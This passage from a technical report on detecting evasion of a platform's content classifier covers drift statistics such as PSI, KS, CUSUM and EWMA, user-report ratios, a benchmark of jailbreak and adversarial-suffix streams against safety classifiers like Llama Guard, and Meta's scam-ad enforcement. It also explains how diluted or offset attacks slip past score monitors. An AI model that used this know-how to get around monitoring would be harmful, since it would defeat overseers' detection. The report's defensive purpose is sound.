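where *q* is a band's share in the reference window and *P* its current share. Only two bands in the table change. They contribute 0.20 × ln(3) = 0.22 and −0.20 × ln(0.667) = 0.08, for a total of 0.30. Du Pisanie, Budde and colleagues (2023), in *A critical review of existing and new population stability testing procedures*, give the usual rule of thumb, in which a PSI below 0.1 means no substantial change and 0.25 or more means a substantial one.

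The same review reports strong criticism of that rule, because the PSI that chance can produce depends on the number of posts and bands. With 10,000 posts in these four bands, chance would push the PSI above roughly 0.001 only 1% of the time, so even a value of 0.05 would be remarkable. With 30 posts, at least one of the two 10% bands would be empty in about 8% of samples, which would make the PSI infinite. The index also ignores movement within a band, so it would not have changed if the scam posts had fallen from 0.79 to 0.61. One band boundary should therefore be exactly at the action threshold.

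The KS distance and the PSI both compare one batch of posts with the reference and then start afresh with the next. A cumulative sum, or CUSUM, carries evidence forward, so a small fall that lasts can build up to an alarm. Franck, Driscoll and colleagues (2025), in *Monitoring the calibration of probability forecasts*, trace the method to work on quality control by Page in 1954. Machine-learning engineers often call it the Page–Hinkley test. The version that watches for a fall is:

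*C*<sub>i</sub> = max(0, *C*<sub>i−1</sub> − *y*<sub>i</sub> − *k*)

Each reading *y*<sub>i</sub> is the current mean score minus its ordinary mean, divided by its ordinary standard deviation. The allowance *k* is usually half the size of the fall the team wants to catch quickly. The alarm goes off when *C* exceeds a limit *h*.

Suppose that in attack-free weeks the hourly mean score of known-bad posts averages 0.72 with a standard deviation of 0.05. The wave lowers the mean by 2,000 × 0.25 ÷ 10,000 = 0.05, or one standard deviation. With *k* = 0.5 and *h* = 5, a run of readings might look like this:

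| Hour | Mean score | *y* | *C* |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.74 | 0.4 | 0 |
| 2 | 0.69 | −0.6 | 0.1 |
| 3 (wave begins) | 0.66 | −1.2 | 0.8 |
| 4 | 0.68 | −0.8 | 1.1 |
| 5 | 0.62 | −2.0 | 2.6 |
| 6 | 0.70 | −0.4 | 2.5 |
| 7 | 0.65 | −1.4 | 3.4 |
| 8 | 0.66 | −1.2 | 4.1 |
| 9 | 0.67 | −1.0 | 4.6 |
| 10 | 0.64 | −1.6 | 5.7 (alarm) |

None of these readings is more than two standard deviations below normal, so an ordinary control chart, which raises an alarm at three, would not have detected the fall. According to *Time Weighted Control Charts in Phase II*, a textbook chapter, a CUSUM with these settings takes 10.4 readings on average to detect a shift of one standard deviation, compared with 43.9 for the ordinary chart. For a shift of half a standard deviation, the averages are 38 and 155. The ordinary chart detects very large shifts slightly sooner, so engineers often run both.

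The same chapter gives an average of 465 readings between false alarms for a CUSUM that tests for both rises and falls. Testing only for falls roughly doubles that to 930, or about 39 days of hourly readings. On these assumptions, the invented platform would usually detect the wave after about 10 hours and 870 scam posts. If it relied on its 500 human labels a day, 28,000 scam posts would get through before the first full week of results came back. The calculation optimistically treats the hourly readings as independent. A real platform would at least need a separate baseline mean for each hour of the week.

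A close relative of the CUSUM is the exponentially weighted moving average, or EWMA, which updates a running mean with each new reading:

*z*<sub>i</sub> = λ*x*<sub>i</sub> + (1 − λ)*z*<sub>i−1</sub>

A small λ gives older readings more weight and makes the average behave much like a CUSUM, while a large λ makes it depend mostly on the latest reading. Both methods, when applied to mean scores, miss changes that leave the mean the same, such as when some posts' scores rise and others fall by an equal total amount. No statistic computed from scores can detect an attack that leaves their whole distribution unchanged.

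### Why the whole stream hides the wave

Across the platform, the same 2,000 posts make up 0.2% of traffic. The mean score falls by 2,000 × 0.25 ÷ 1,000,000 = 0.0005, and the KS distance is 0.002. With scores split into two bands at the threshold, the PSI is also about 0.0005, which is 1/200 of the lower mark in the bankers' rule. The table also includes a medium-sized group, such as one language, on the assumption that all 2,000 posts fall within it.

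| Group compared | Posts a day | Fall in mean score | KS distance | Posts needed before the distance exceeds the 1% level |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| All posts | 1,000,000 | 0.0005 | 0.002 | 660,000 |
| One language | 50,000 | 0.01 | 0.04 | 1,700 |
| Known-bad sources | 10,000 | 0.05 | 0.20 | 66 |

Diluting the wave a hundredfold multiplies the number of posts needed to detect it by 10,000. The invented platform receives 660,000 posts in 16 hours, but even a large platform cannot rely on simply waiting for enough posts, because ordinary traffic changes from day to day. The last column allows only for chance and is calculated as if that traffic stayed exactly the same.

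In an example from Du Pisanie and colleagues, the share of men among 100,000 bank customers rises from 50% to 50.5%. The KS test rejects the hypothesis of no change, since chance would produce such a gap only 0.15% of the time, but the change would matter to few bankers. Its KS distance is 0.005, two and a half times the distance the wave causes across the invented platform. A test sensitive enough to detect the wave in the whole stream would therefore also detect many trivial changes.

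Harmless changes can also cancel the wave's effect on the mean score. If harmless posts average 0.03 in one language and 0.08 in another, and 1% of the platform's posts shift from the first language to the second, the mean rises by 0.0005, exactly as much as the wave lowers it. A common remedy for oversensitive tests is to add a tolerance. *Amazon SageMaker Model Monitor* (2021) describes a test that ignores differences in the mean smaller than an amount the user chooses. On the invented platform, any tolerance large enough to ignore a small shift between languages would also ignore the wave.

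Many of the score changes that trigger a whole-stream test also occur far from the action threshold. *On the Reliable Detection of Concept Drift from Streaming Unlabeled Data* (2017) credits score monitoring with reducing the problem to a single stream of numbers, but criticizes the existing methods for reacting to any change in the scores, including changes that don't affect the classifier's decisions. If a redesigned posting form moves 1% of harmless posts from 0.02 to 0.04, the KS distance is 0.01, five times that of the wave, although none of the classifier's decisions change.

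The KS test is also weak at high scores, where the wave is, because it lacks power in the tails of a distribution (Moscovich Eiger, Nadler and Spiegelman, 2013, *The Calibrated Kolmogorov-Smirnov Test*). On the invented platform, the number of posts at or above 0.80 falls from 9,000 to 7,000, a change more than 20 times larger than chance would usually cause. But the test uses one alarm level for the whole range of scores, set by chance variation in the crowded middle. For a full day's million posts, that level is about 0.0016, so a distance of 0.002 only just exceeds it.

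Adding posts can even raise the average. Suppose the operators leave their old posts alone and add 2,000 new ones that score 0.70. If live posts average 0.05 and removed ones 0.95, the platform's mean score was 0.058 before the addition. The new posts raise it by 0.0013, more than twice as much as rewriting lowered it, because even a disguised scam scores far above the average post. If the operators instead rewrite the old 2,000 posts and add about 780 more, the mean stays the same. A manager watching for a falling average might conclude in the first case that the classifier was getting better at detecting scams, and would see no change in the second.

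### Comparing posts from known-bad sources

A platform can counter dilution by comparing the scores of smaller groups in which abuse is common. *Agent-Based Output Drift Detection for Breast Cancer Response Prediction* uses a separate monitor for each hospital site, and a platform can do the same for each language or surface. But more monitors produce more false alarms, so it is better to monitor a few groups chosen for the amount of abuse they contain. Known-bad sources have the highest concentration of abuse of any group that a platform can identify without new labels.

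A CUSUM of the share of known-bad posts below 0.80 is probably a better choice than a CUSUM of the mean, because it would respond to both added and rewritten posts. If the operators add 2,000 posts at 0.70 without changing the old ones, the group's mean falls from 0.72 to 0.717, far too little for the CUSUM of the mean to detect. But the share of the group's posts below the threshold rises from 40% to 50%, so the KS distance is 0.10.

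The group's scores would also fall if the scam operation gave up and its 2,000 high-scoring posts disappeared. The mean score of the remaining 8,000 would be about 0.66, a slightly larger fall than the wave causes, and the KS distance would be 0.10, so the platform would get an alarm because an abuser had left. Counts separate the two cases better than averages do. In the wave, the group still publishes 10,000 posts, and the number scoring from 0.60 to 0.80 rises from 1,000 to 3,000. After a departure, the group publishes only 8,000 posts, and the number in that range stays at 1,000.

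The way a platform builds its list of known-bad sources can also make scores fall when nobody is trying to evade the classifier. A source often joins the list because one of its posts scored high enough for removal. Such a high score is often partly due to chance, so the source's later posts will tend to score lower. A week in which the platform adds many sources could therefore look like an evasion wave. The comparison is fairer if sources in the current and reference groups have been on the list for a similar length of time.

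The test's most important weakness is that a competent operator can buy new accounts, register new web addresses and redraw the images, so that none of the new posts belong to the group. The test works because replacing everything at once costs money and many operators don't bother. It is good at catching waves from established spammers but poor at catching newcomers.

### Setting the alarm level

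Formulas for chance variation give only a starting point. Du Pisanie and colleagues describe a method that works for both the KS distance and the PSI. An analyst repeatedly draws random samples from the reference proportions, computes the statistic for each, and sets the threshold at the value that only 1% or 5% of the samples exceed. This accounts for sample size and the number of bands, but not for the variation caused by weekends, football finals or bursts of posts, which is present only in real attack-free traffic.

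Repeated testing raises the level further. A platform that checks known-bad sources after every 300 posts runs about 33 tests a day, so at a 1% significance level it would get a false alarm every three days on average. To control false alarms over a whole period instead of for each test, Leong's method runs the monitor over 50 attack-free streams, records the highest KS distance in each, and sets the alarm level at the 97th percentile of those 50 peaks. About 3% of attack-free streams should then raise an alarm.

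The measured false-alarm rates ranged from 2.0% for one classifier to 9.5% for another. Leong notes that the 97th percentile of 50 numbers depends almost entirely on the two largest, so the alarm level is quite uncertain. The measured rates are also not fully independent, because some of the same prompts were used both to set the alarm levels and to check them. A platform with a year of logs can reduce both problems by using hundreds of attack-free days and reserving some for checking. If each stream is a day, a 3% rate still means about 11 false alarms a year from a single monitor.

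*KAISEN* (2026), which audits models that predict patients' health risks, shows that raising a monitor's alarm limit can reduce false alarms but make detection slower and less reliable. In 48 simulated runs, a CUSUM with its alarm limit at 4 standard deviations detected the change 41 times, with a mean delay of 1.5 time windows, and raised 59 false alarms. With the limit at 8, it detected the change 38 times, with a mean delay of 2.9 windows, and raised 11 false alarms. A platform would probably accept that trade-off if people had to investigate every alarm, though the right balance depends on how fast its attacks grow.

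### Detection when the whole stream changes

Leong's main benchmark tested a KS monitor on two smaller classifiers, DeBERTa and Text-Moderation, and two larger ones built on language models, Llama Guard 3 and ShieldGemma. Each test stream had 500 harmless prompts followed by 300 of one of five other kinds: paraphrased harmful prompts, harmful prompts in Singlish (a variety of English spoken in Singapore), harmful passages combined with long harmless text, jailbreaks from public collections, and harmful prompts with machine-optimised suffixes meant to fool a classifier. With 20 random repetitions and two window sizes, this made 800 runs.

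The monitor succeeded in 694 of the 800 runs, or 86.8%. A run counted as a success if the monitor raised an alarm after the change and none on a matching stream of harmless prompts. Every changed stream set off an alarm eventually, so the other 106 runs failed because the monitor raised an alarm too early or on harmless prompts. With a window of 100 prompts, a successful alarm came on average 39.7 prompts after the change. A window of 200 prompts took longer to detect the change but gave slightly fewer false alarms.

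These results are good, but the task was easy. Before the change, all the prompts were harmless, and afterwards they all came from the new collection, most of which was harmful. The monitor had to detect abuse replacing ordinary use, whereas an evasion wave adds a small amount of disguised abuse to ordinary use. One of the five tests was unintentionally even easier because the software cut each prompt to its first 1,000 characters. Most of the long prompts lost their harmful passage, so the monitor was detecting only the harmless text around it.

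Detection speed depended on the combination of classifier and change. Detecting paraphrased prompts took 28 prompts on average with DeBERTa's scores and 70 with Llama Guard's. With Llama Guard's scores, detecting the optimised suffixes took 28 prompts and detecting the Singlish prompts took 94. An alarm setting that works for one classifier may therefore be wrong for its replacement. Gradual changes took longer to detect. In a separate test with DeBERTa and paraphrased prompts, the KS monitor took 94 prompts to detect a change that built up over 50 prompts and 210 to detect one that built up over 200.

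### Diluted attacks

Leong then simulated attacks that mixed a constant share of harmful prompts into a harmless stream 5,000 prompts long. The shares ranged from 4% to 30%, with 20 streams at each share. The monitors had a target false-alarm rate of 5%.

| Monitor | Smallest share detected in at least 80% of streams | Prompts until the alarm at that share | Prompts until the alarm at a 12% share |
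|---|---|---|---|
| KS, window of 100 | 20% | 365 | 1,421 |
| CUSUM | 4% | 931 | 88 |
| EWMA | 4% | 917 | 97 |

At a 12% share, the KS monitor found 55% of the attacks, while the CUSUM found all of them. The KS monitor performs poorly because it tests at most 100 prompts at a time. In a sample that small, chance alone can produce a distance of 0.16, so a 4% share stays hidden however long the attack continues. A window of 2,000 prompts would reduce that distance to about 0.04. The 20% figure therefore applies to a KS monitor with a short window, not to the KS test in general.

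The results for CUSUM and EWMA are encouraging, but the test had limitations. Leong drew the harmful scores from a smooth curve fitted to DeBERTa's scores for paraphrased prompts, not from the scores themselves, and started every monitor at the moment the attack began. The false-alarm rates also differed, at 8% for KS, 6% for CUSUM and 4% for EWMA. The lowest share tested was 4%, so the true limit could be lower.

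The wave on the invented platform is harder to detect. It makes up 0.2% of all posts, a twentieth of the smallest share Leong tested, and each rewritten post's score has fallen only from 0.95 to 0.70. In the simulation, harmful prompts replaced harmless ones that scored close to zero, so each replacement shifted the average much more. The wave makes up 20% of posts from known-bad sources, well inside the range where CUSUM and EWMA worked, but both tests would still be slower than in the table because each post's score changes less.

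### Mixed harmless traffic

Leong's harmless prompts came mostly from a single dataset, and real traffic is more varied. To test the effect of that variety, Leong used DeBERTa to score 3,768 harmless prompts from five sources, including general conversation, code and creative writing. With alarm levels set on the original dataset, the KS monitor's false-alarm rate rose from 4.3% to 23.4% on the mixed prompts. Resetting the levels on a representative sample of the mixed prompts lowered the rate to 2.6%.

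Creative writing caused most of the false alarms. DeBERTa scored 62% of the creative prompts as unsafe, and Leong left those out of the test, along with every other prompt that scored above 0.5. The remaining creative prompts still had a pattern of scores unusual enough to set off alarms. A real platform cannot leave out the harmless posts that its classifier misjudges, so uncalibrated monitors might do even worse there.

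CUSUM's false-alarm rate on mixed traffic rose to about 100% in the run that produced the KS figures above. In a separate run of what should have been the same experiment, it rose only from 6.1% to 6.6%. Leong did not find out why the results differed and does not claim that CUSUM handles mixed traffic.

A CUSUM accumulates evidence, which makes it sensitive to small attacks but also to errors in the baseline. If ordinary traffic averages 0.6 standard deviations below the assumed mean, a CUSUM for detecting falls, with an allowance of 0.5 and a limit of 5, would raise a false alarm after about 26 readings on average, instead of about 930. The same error would shift a KS test's result by a constant amount, which might or might not be enough to trigger an alarm. If the assumed mean is too low, the CUSUM becomes less sensitive to real attacks, because scores must fall below that mean before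 the fall starts to count.

To use the CUSUM to detect diluted attacks, a platform therefore has to measure the test's false-alarm rate on its own traffic, in attack-free weeks that were not used to set the baseline. If the alarm goes off every few days in those weeks, the baseline is wrong or the group is too mixed, and splitting the group by language or surface is likely to help more than raising the limit. Until the CUSUM passes this check, a KS test on known-bad sources with a window of several hundred posts is the safer choice, although it will miss smaller waves.

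## Comparing user reports with the classifier's catches

Every score test depends on the classifier that abusers have learned to fool, and the most sensitive test covers only sources the platform already distrusts. User reports avoid both limitations because they come from people who have seen the post, and people can often recognise a scam regardless of its spelling or sender. A rise in reports may mean that the classifier is missing more abuse or that there is more abuse overall, so the platform compares reports with the classifier's catches. More abuse raises both counts, whereas a fall in recall raises reports and lowers catches.

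### Why falling recall separates the counts

Let *V* be the number of violating posts a day and *r* the classifier's recall. Suppose the classifier acts before anyone sees a post, so that users can report only what it leaves up, and each missed violation draws *q* valid reports on average. Then:

catches = *V* × *r*

valid reports = *V* × (1 − *r*) × *q*

valid reports ÷ catches = *q* × (1 − *r*) ÷ *r*

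The volume of abuse cancels out, so the ratio doesn't change if abuse doubles and recall stays the same. If recall (*r*) falls from 90% to 70%, the ratio rises almost fourfold, because (1 − *r*) ÷ *r* goes from 0.11 to 0.43.

In practice the platform doesn't know at once which reports are valid. Users also report posts that annoy them or that they disagree with. If *B* is the number of these other reports, the quantity the platform can track is the log ratio:

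*L* = ln(report rate ÷ catch rate) = ln[(*V* × (1 − *r*) × *q* + *B*) ÷ (*V* × *r*)]

Both rates are per 1,000 posts, so dividing the raw counts gives the same ratio. On a log scale, a doubling and a halving are changes of equal size, +0.69 and −0.69, which suits CUSUM and similar tests.

### Four cases on the invented platform

If each missed violation leads to an average of 0.2 valid reports and users file 800 other reports a day, an ordinary day brings 200 valid reports and 1,000 reports in total.

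| Per day | Violating posts | Catches | Missed violations | Reports | Reports per catch | Change in *L* |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary day | 10,000 | 9,000 | 1,000 | 1,000 | 0.11 | none |
| The wave | 10,000 | 7,000 | 3,000 | 1,400 | 0.20 | +0.59 |
| 40% more abuse, same recall | 14,000 | 12,600 | 1,400 | 1,080 | 0.09 | −0.26 |
| A wave that also grows | 13,000 | 9,000 | 4,000 | 1,600 | 0.18 | +0.47 |
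| 600 false reports | 10,000 | 9,000 | 1,000 | 1,600 | 0.18 | +0.47 |

In the wave, catches fall by 22% and reports rise by 40%, so reports per catch rise by 80%.

When abuse grows by 40% at unchanged recall, catches also grow by 40%, but reports grow by only 8% because most are unrelated to missed violations. *L* therefore falls, even though users see 400 more violating posts a day. *L* measures how well the classifier is keeping up with abuse, so a team that wants to know how much harm users suffer needs a different metric.

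In the growing wave, the scam operators raise their output from 2,000 posts a day to 5,000 and try several wordings. The classifier still catches 2,000 a day and misses the other 3,000. Total catches stay at 9,000, so a dashboard of removals shows no change even though missed violations quadruple, and user reports provide the only warning.

A burst of 600 false reports produces the same two totals as the growing wave, so no statistic computed from those totals can distinguish them. Reviewers can tell them apart by reading 50 reports drawn at random, which takes an hour or two. Half of the reports are valid during the wave, compared with one in eight during the burst, so the sample should contain about 25 valid reports in the first case and about 6 in the second.

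*L* can also rise when abuse declines. If recall stayed at 90% and abuse fell to about 7,780 posts, the classifier would catch 7,000, the same number as in the wave. Users would file about 956 reports, slightly fewer than usual, but catches would fall by more, so *L* would rise by 0.21. In *Accounting for Trust and Safety*, a theoretical paper, Meta researchers Agarwal, Sohi and Cornelison (2026) warn of the same problem in a related ratio, confirmed reports divided by removals. Anything that reduces removals for reasons unrelated to quality, such as narrower rules, can raise that ratio. They advise analysts to watch the number of removals as well and to rule out a change of scope whenever it falls. But removals also fall in an evasion wave, so this check can't show whether evasion rose or abuse declined. The report rate is more useful because it rises from 1.0 to 1.4 per 1,000 posts in the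 wave and falls to 0.96 when abuse declines. A sensible alarm therefore requires both *L* and the report rate to be unusually high.

### Making the counts comparable

If chance were the only source of variation, a rise of 0.59 in *L* would stand out within an hour or two. The invented platform gets about 42 reports and 375 catches an hour, which would give the hourly *L* a standard deviation of about 0.16. Real reports vary more, because one widely seen post can draw dozens of them and people complain more on some days than others.

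User reports also arrive late. A user may see a post hours after it goes up and report it later still, whereas catches fall as soon as the wave begins. If half of the valid reports arrive on the day of posting and half on the next, the first day of the wave brings 1,200 reports instead of 1,400, and *L* rises by 0.43. Most of that early rise comes from the fall in catches, which is ambiguous until the remaining reports arrive the next day.

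Agarwal and colleagues insist on counting reports by cohort, assigning each one to the day of the post rather than the day of the complaint. Otherwise, a platform might compare reports about last week's posts with this week's catches. A platform that wants an early warning can't wait for every report on a cohort, but it can compare cohorts at the same age. For example, it can divide the reports filed within six hours of posting by the catches among the same posts, then compare the result with the same ratio for earlier weeks. The researchers also count one case per post and type of harm, however many people report it. This prevents a single heavily reported post from setting off the alarm, but it ignores how widely a scam has spread.

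As with scores, splitting the counts by surface, region or language makes a concentrated wave much easier to see. Suppose the scam operation posts in only one language, which has 50,000 of the platform's million daily posts and a twentieth of the abuse and reports unrelated to the operation. On an ordinary day, the classifier catches 2,350 posts in that language and users file 50 reports. During the wave, the classifier catches 350 posts a day and users file 450 reports. Reports per catch rise from 0.02 to 1.29, and *L* rises by 4.1, seven times its rise across the whole platform.

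Splitting by complaint type helps in a different way, by removing reports unrelated to the abuse. If the platform could set aside half of the 800 other reports, the wave would raise *L* by 0.76, or by 1.35 if it could set aside all of them. Users often pick the wrong category from a menu, so broad categories such as "scam or spam" are safer than narrow ones.

Each slice is another monitor that can raise a false alarm. Agarwal and colleagues calculate that if each has a 2.5% risk of a false alarm and the slices are independent, the chance of at least one is 39.7% with 20 slices and 92.0% with 100. Small slices also have hours with no catches or no reports, which make the logarithm undefined. Adding 0.5 to both counts avoids that, but a slice with three reports a day is still too small to monitor hourly.

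### Finding new attacks at Facebook

Facebook was using report trends in this way ten years ago. Its *Spam Fighting @Scale 2016* (2016) describes a November 2016 conference where two Facebook data scientists, Wendy Roberts and Josh Krivoshein, spoke about using feedback from users to measure spam. According to a summary of the method from the @Scale conference series, Facebook tracked trends in user reports by geography, attack method, content type and location on the site, such as the News Feed or Groups. It did this because automated systems rely on signals that have accompanied spam in the past, and spammers keep changing those signals. A cluster of reports can point to a method that no existing signal covers. Analysts then classified each attack they found and fed its signals back into the automated systems.

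The summary contains no detection times or false-alarm rates, so it is evidence only that a large platform found report trends useful. It also describes trends in reports alone. Dividing reports by the classifier's catches is a refinement for detecting evasion.

In 2011, Stein and colleagues named user feedback as one of Facebook's two advantages over attackers, along with its view of the whole site. They counted both explicit reports and implicit feedback, such as deleting a post or rejecting a friend request. Far more people give implicit feedback than file reports, so it would give the monitor larger counts, although people delete posts for many innocent reasons.

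Feedback mattered most for detecting malware. A malicious program sends messages from its victim's usual computer and account, so Facebook could not detect it from network addresses. Stein and colleagues found that combining a basic message classifier with spam reports was the most effective defence. The system treated a user as infected if the classifier flagged many of their messages as suspicious and many of their friends marked the messages as spam. Neither signal had to be conclusive, which is useful in an evasion wave, when a disguised post may still score 0.70.

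### Weighing reports by who files them

Anyone who knows that reports matter can file false ones. A group may report a journalist to get the journalist's account removed, or a spammer may report rivals. Someone could also set off false alarms until the platform's staff stop trusting reports. Facebook responded by tracking reporters' reputations and limiting how often they could report, which the 2011 paper covers in a single sentence.

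Stein and colleagues give no formula, but a simple example shows the effect each measure can have. Suppose the invented platform weights each report by the share of that user's earlier reports that reviewers upheld, and gives accounts without a history a weight of 0.05. Reports from ordinary users have an average weight of 0.2, so the 1,000 reports on an ordinary day have a total weight of 200. If the 600 false reports come from new accounts, they add 30 to that total, a rise of 15%. The wave's 400 extra reports come from ordinary users and add 80, a rise of 40%.

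A rate limit works when a few accounts file many false reports. If 20 accounts file the 600 false reports and the platform counts at most three a day from each, only 60 count. The limit has no effect if 600 accounts file one each, so the platform then has to rely on reputation.

A platform that gives less weight to new reporters also discounts many genuine scam victims, who have never reported anything before. A patient attacker can also earn a good reputation by reporting real spam for a few weeks, then use it to make false reports count for more. It is therefore better to keep the weighted and unweighted counts side by side. If only the unweighted count rises, false reporting is the more likely explanation, but reviewers should check a sample before anyone dismisses the increase.

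### What confirmed reports prove

Once reviewers have upheld a report, it supports a stronger conclusion. Each upheld report is a violation that the classifier missed, so the total is a minimum for the number of missed violations. Agarwal and colleagues turn this into a maximum for recall:

recall ≤ *T* ÷ (*T* + (1 − *δ*) × *C*)

Here *T* is the number of correct removals, *C* the number of posts removed after a confirmed report, and *δ* an upper limit on the share of those posts that were not misses, for instance because the rules changed in between. On the invented platform with *δ* = 0, the ceiling on recall is 9,000 ÷ 9,200, or 97.8%, on an ordinary day and 7,000 ÷ 7,600, or 92.1%, during the wave. True recall is 90% and then 70%, so the ceiling is loose. Selective reporting raises the ceiling, but it remains valid no matter who files reports or how few people do.

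The ceiling can therefore be used to test a claim about recall. If the platform has promised 95% recall, confirmed misses above about 5.3% of removals show that it has broken the promise. During the wave, reviewers reach that level after confirming 369 of the 600 valid reports on a day's posts, and can then stop. A ceiling above 95% doesn't show that the platform kept its promise, since users may not have reported the other misses. The calculated ceiling is too low if *T* leaves out violations that another system removed. Agarwal and colleagues have not tried the calculation on real data.

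Meta publishes nearly the same fraction, which it calls the proactive rate: the share of the content it acted on that it found before users reported it (Meta, *Proactive rate*). If the invented platform upheld every valid report, its proactive rate would be 97.8% on ordinary days and 92.1% during the wave, exactly the ceiling on recall. People easily mistake the proactive rate for recall. Facebook (2021) announced that its proactive rate for hate speech had risen from 23.6% to over 97%, but conceded that the rate "doesn't tell us what we are missing" and called prevalence the more important measure.

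A platform can also raise its proactive rate by neglecting reports. If the invented platform ignored 96% of valid reports, the rate would be 99.9% on ordinary days and 99.7% during the wave, a drop too small to serve as much of a warning. Facebook employees made a related complaint to the Wall Street Journal in 2021. According to Gizmodo's summary, the company had cut the time reviewers spent on hate-speech complaints and reduced the number of complaints, which the employees said made its automated systems look more successful than they were. An early-warning monitor should therefore count reports when users file them, before anyone decides whether to act on them.

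### Harms that few people report

The signal depends on *q*, the number of valid reports each missed violation draws, and for some harms *q* is close to zero. People who look for pirated films or illegal drugs have no reason to report what they find. Victims of a convincing investment scam don't know they are victims until the money has gone, perhaps weeks later. If the wave's posts drew 0.02 reports each instead of 0.2, reports would rise only from 1,000 to 1,040. *L* would still rise by 0.29 because catches fall, but that is hard to distinguish from the 0.21 rise that a decline in abuse would cause.

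The weak correlation between prevalence and confirmed reports at Pinterest is a reason not to use reports to measure how much abuse there is. Dobi and colleagues also warn against relying on reports alone, because some audiences want the content and rare categories draw too few reports. It is less clear what the correlation means for the log ratio, because the paper gives no coefficient and doesn't specify whether the correlation is across policy areas or over time. If people report nudity more readily than self-harm, reports will be a poor guide to which is more common, but a monitor that compares each category with its own past can still work. If the relationship between reports and prevalence changes from month to month within a category, *q* is unstable and *L* will be too.

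A platform can check *q* for each type of abuse by counting how many of the missed violations in last month's labelled samples had been reported. At 0.2 reports per violation, a few hundred missed violations are enough for a rough figure. Stein and colleagues describe a faster source, a small holdout group of users for whom the system classifies content but doesn't act on it, so that engineers can see how recipients react. Showing people known scams for this purpose would be hard to justify. Posts that the classifier recognises may also draw more reports than disguised ones, which would make *q* look too high.

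### When the product changes

Making the reporting button more prominent can look like an attack in the data. If the change doubles every kind of report, the invented platform receives 2,000 a day and *L* rises by 0.69, more than it does during the wave. Making the button less prominent is more dangerous because it can hide a real attack. If a redesign halves reports, the platform receives only 700 a day during the wave, fewer than the usual 1,000, and *L* falls slightly. The platform should log changes to the reporting menu as it logs new model versions, and start a new reference window after each change.

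Counting rules can affect the proactive rate as much as reporting buttons do, even when abusers' behavior stays the same. Meta's *Corrections and adjustments* records that until late 2022 the company could count a removal as proactive even if a user had also reported the post, provided its systems had detected it first. It then began to count such cases as reactive. Until the third quarter of 2023, Meta also treated every comment under a reported post as reported, and when it dropped that rule, the proactive rate rose for several types of violation.

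Platforms also change how much they want to catch. In January 2025 Meta decided to rely more on user reports for less serious violations, and it raised the thresholds of its automated systems to reduce mistakes. According to Meta's *Integrity Reports, First Quarter 2025* (2025), the amount of content it acted on then fell across a range of policy areas, as did the share it found before a user report. Prevalence was largely unchanged for most violations, though violent and graphic content on Facebook rose from 0.06–0.07% of views to about 0.09%. A monitor of *L* would probably have raised alarms in many categories that quarter because the classifiers were catching less, but the cause was Meta's changes to enforcement rather than evasion.

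Blocking an attack successfully can make these measures misleading. In Meta's example, spammers share 10 million posts with the same malicious link. If the company blocks the link before anyone reports it, the proactive rate rises during the attack and falls afterwards, even though its detection technology has not changed. *L* would fall while the blocked posts inflated the number of catches, then rise again when the spammers gave up. An analyst should compare *L* with its level before the attack, because its return to normal would look like a deterioration from its level during the attack.

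### Scam advertisements on Meta's platforms

Meta's handling of scams shows that a company can track user reports and still fail to act on them. Meta bans advertisers only at 95% certainty of fraud, which leaves active a wide range of suspicious advertisers that users are well placed to report. In early 2025 an employee began circulating a weekly "Scammiest Scammer" bulletin, which profiled the advertiser with the most user complaints about scams in the past week, according to the Reuters investigation of November 2025 reproduced by The Pulitzer Prizes. Colleagues praised the bulletin, which was a crude monitor of report trends. But Reuters checked five accounts named in one bulletin and found two still live more than six months later. Meta removed them after Reuters asked about them.

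Meta handled reports about scam messages no better. Its safety staff estimated in 2023 that Facebook and Instagram users were filing about 100,000 valid reports a week about fraudsters who had messaged them, and that the company ignored or wrongly rejected 96% of them. The company said it hoped to dismiss no more than 75% in future. These figures cover only messages, though people often quote them as if they included advertisements.

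In one Canadian case, hackers took over the Facebook account of an air force recruiter and used it to promote a cryptocurrency scheme to her friends. She estimated that Meta received more than 100 reports. A former army colleague lost C$40,000 after about a month, and at least four other military colleagues had also lost money by the time Meta took the account offline. A hundred reports about one account should be easy to notice when reports are counted by account. The colleague had no reason to report it because he thought he was talking to a friend.

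Meta has cited falling user reports as evidence of its success against scam advertising. Its spokesman Andy Stone told Reuters in November 2025 that user reports of scam ads had fallen by 58% over 18 months and that the company had removed more than 134 million scam ads so far that year. Interaksyon's *Meta created ‘playbook’ to fend off pressure to crack down on scammers* (2026), a reprint of a later Reuters article, quotes him as saying that scam reports had fallen by 50% over the past year. Fewer reports and many removals would be expected if recall had improved, but also if users had given up on reporting. Agarwal and colleagues, writing from inside Meta, state as a general rule that a fall in confirmed reports needs an explanation and is never an improvement in itself.

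The surcharge on suspected scammers is another possible explanation. Stone said that tests after its introduction showed a decline in scam reports. Because of the higher price, fewer people see an advertisement and fewer report it, even though it is still running. This reduces harm, but it doesn't mean that the classifier is catching more scams.

Meta removed over 159 million scam advertisements in 2025, 92% of them before anyone reported them, according to its *Integrity Reports, H1 2026* (2026). If those removals were correct, the reasoning of Agarwal and colleagues implies that Meta's systems caught at most about 92% of the scam advertisements users could have seen. The true share could be much lower, but outsiders cannot determine it. Platformer's *Meta has a scam problem* notes that no platform publishes the prevalence of scams.

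According to the European Commission's *Commission preliminarily finds Meta in breach of the Digital Services Act* (3 December 2026), millions of deceptive advertisements on Facebook and Instagram have generated billions of views in the EU. The Commission's preliminary view is that Meta failed to introduce measures to detect fake accounts that post scam advertisements in bulk, and did not give users adequate tools to report them. If the Commission confirms these findings, it can fine Meta up to 6% of its worldwide annual turnover.

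Meta "firmly" rejected the findings, according to ABC News' *EU regulator calls on Meta to overhaul how it handles scam ads* (2026), and pointed to 159 million advertisements and 16 million scam-linked accounts removed in the past year. Those counts show that Meta acts against scams, but not how many it misses. If the Commission is right about the tools, part of the earlier fall in reports may be due to how hard it was to complain. The Commission wants Meta to make it easy for users to report large numbers of suspected scam advertisements. If Meta does so, reports will probably rise at first even if the number of scams stays the same, and its analysts will need a new baseline before they can interpret the increase.

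## Measuring a pile-up just below the action threshold

User reports reveal a wave only after people have seen the posts. Scores can reveal it sooner, because rewritten posts tend to gather in the near-threshold band, a fixed range of scores just below the action threshold. On the invented platform, the band runs from 0.60 to 0.80 and normally contains 4,000 of the day's million posts. All 2,000 rewritten scam posts land in it, at about 0.70. They make up 0.2% of the platform's traffic but a third of the posts in the band. Counting posts in the band therefore avoids much of the dilution from other traffic, and it works even if the operators have replaced every account, link and image.

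### Why posts gather there

Disguising a scam with odd spellings and vague wording makes it less convincing, and each new version takes time to write and test. Operators have little reason to keep changing a message that gets through, so many will stop at the first version that does and copy it.

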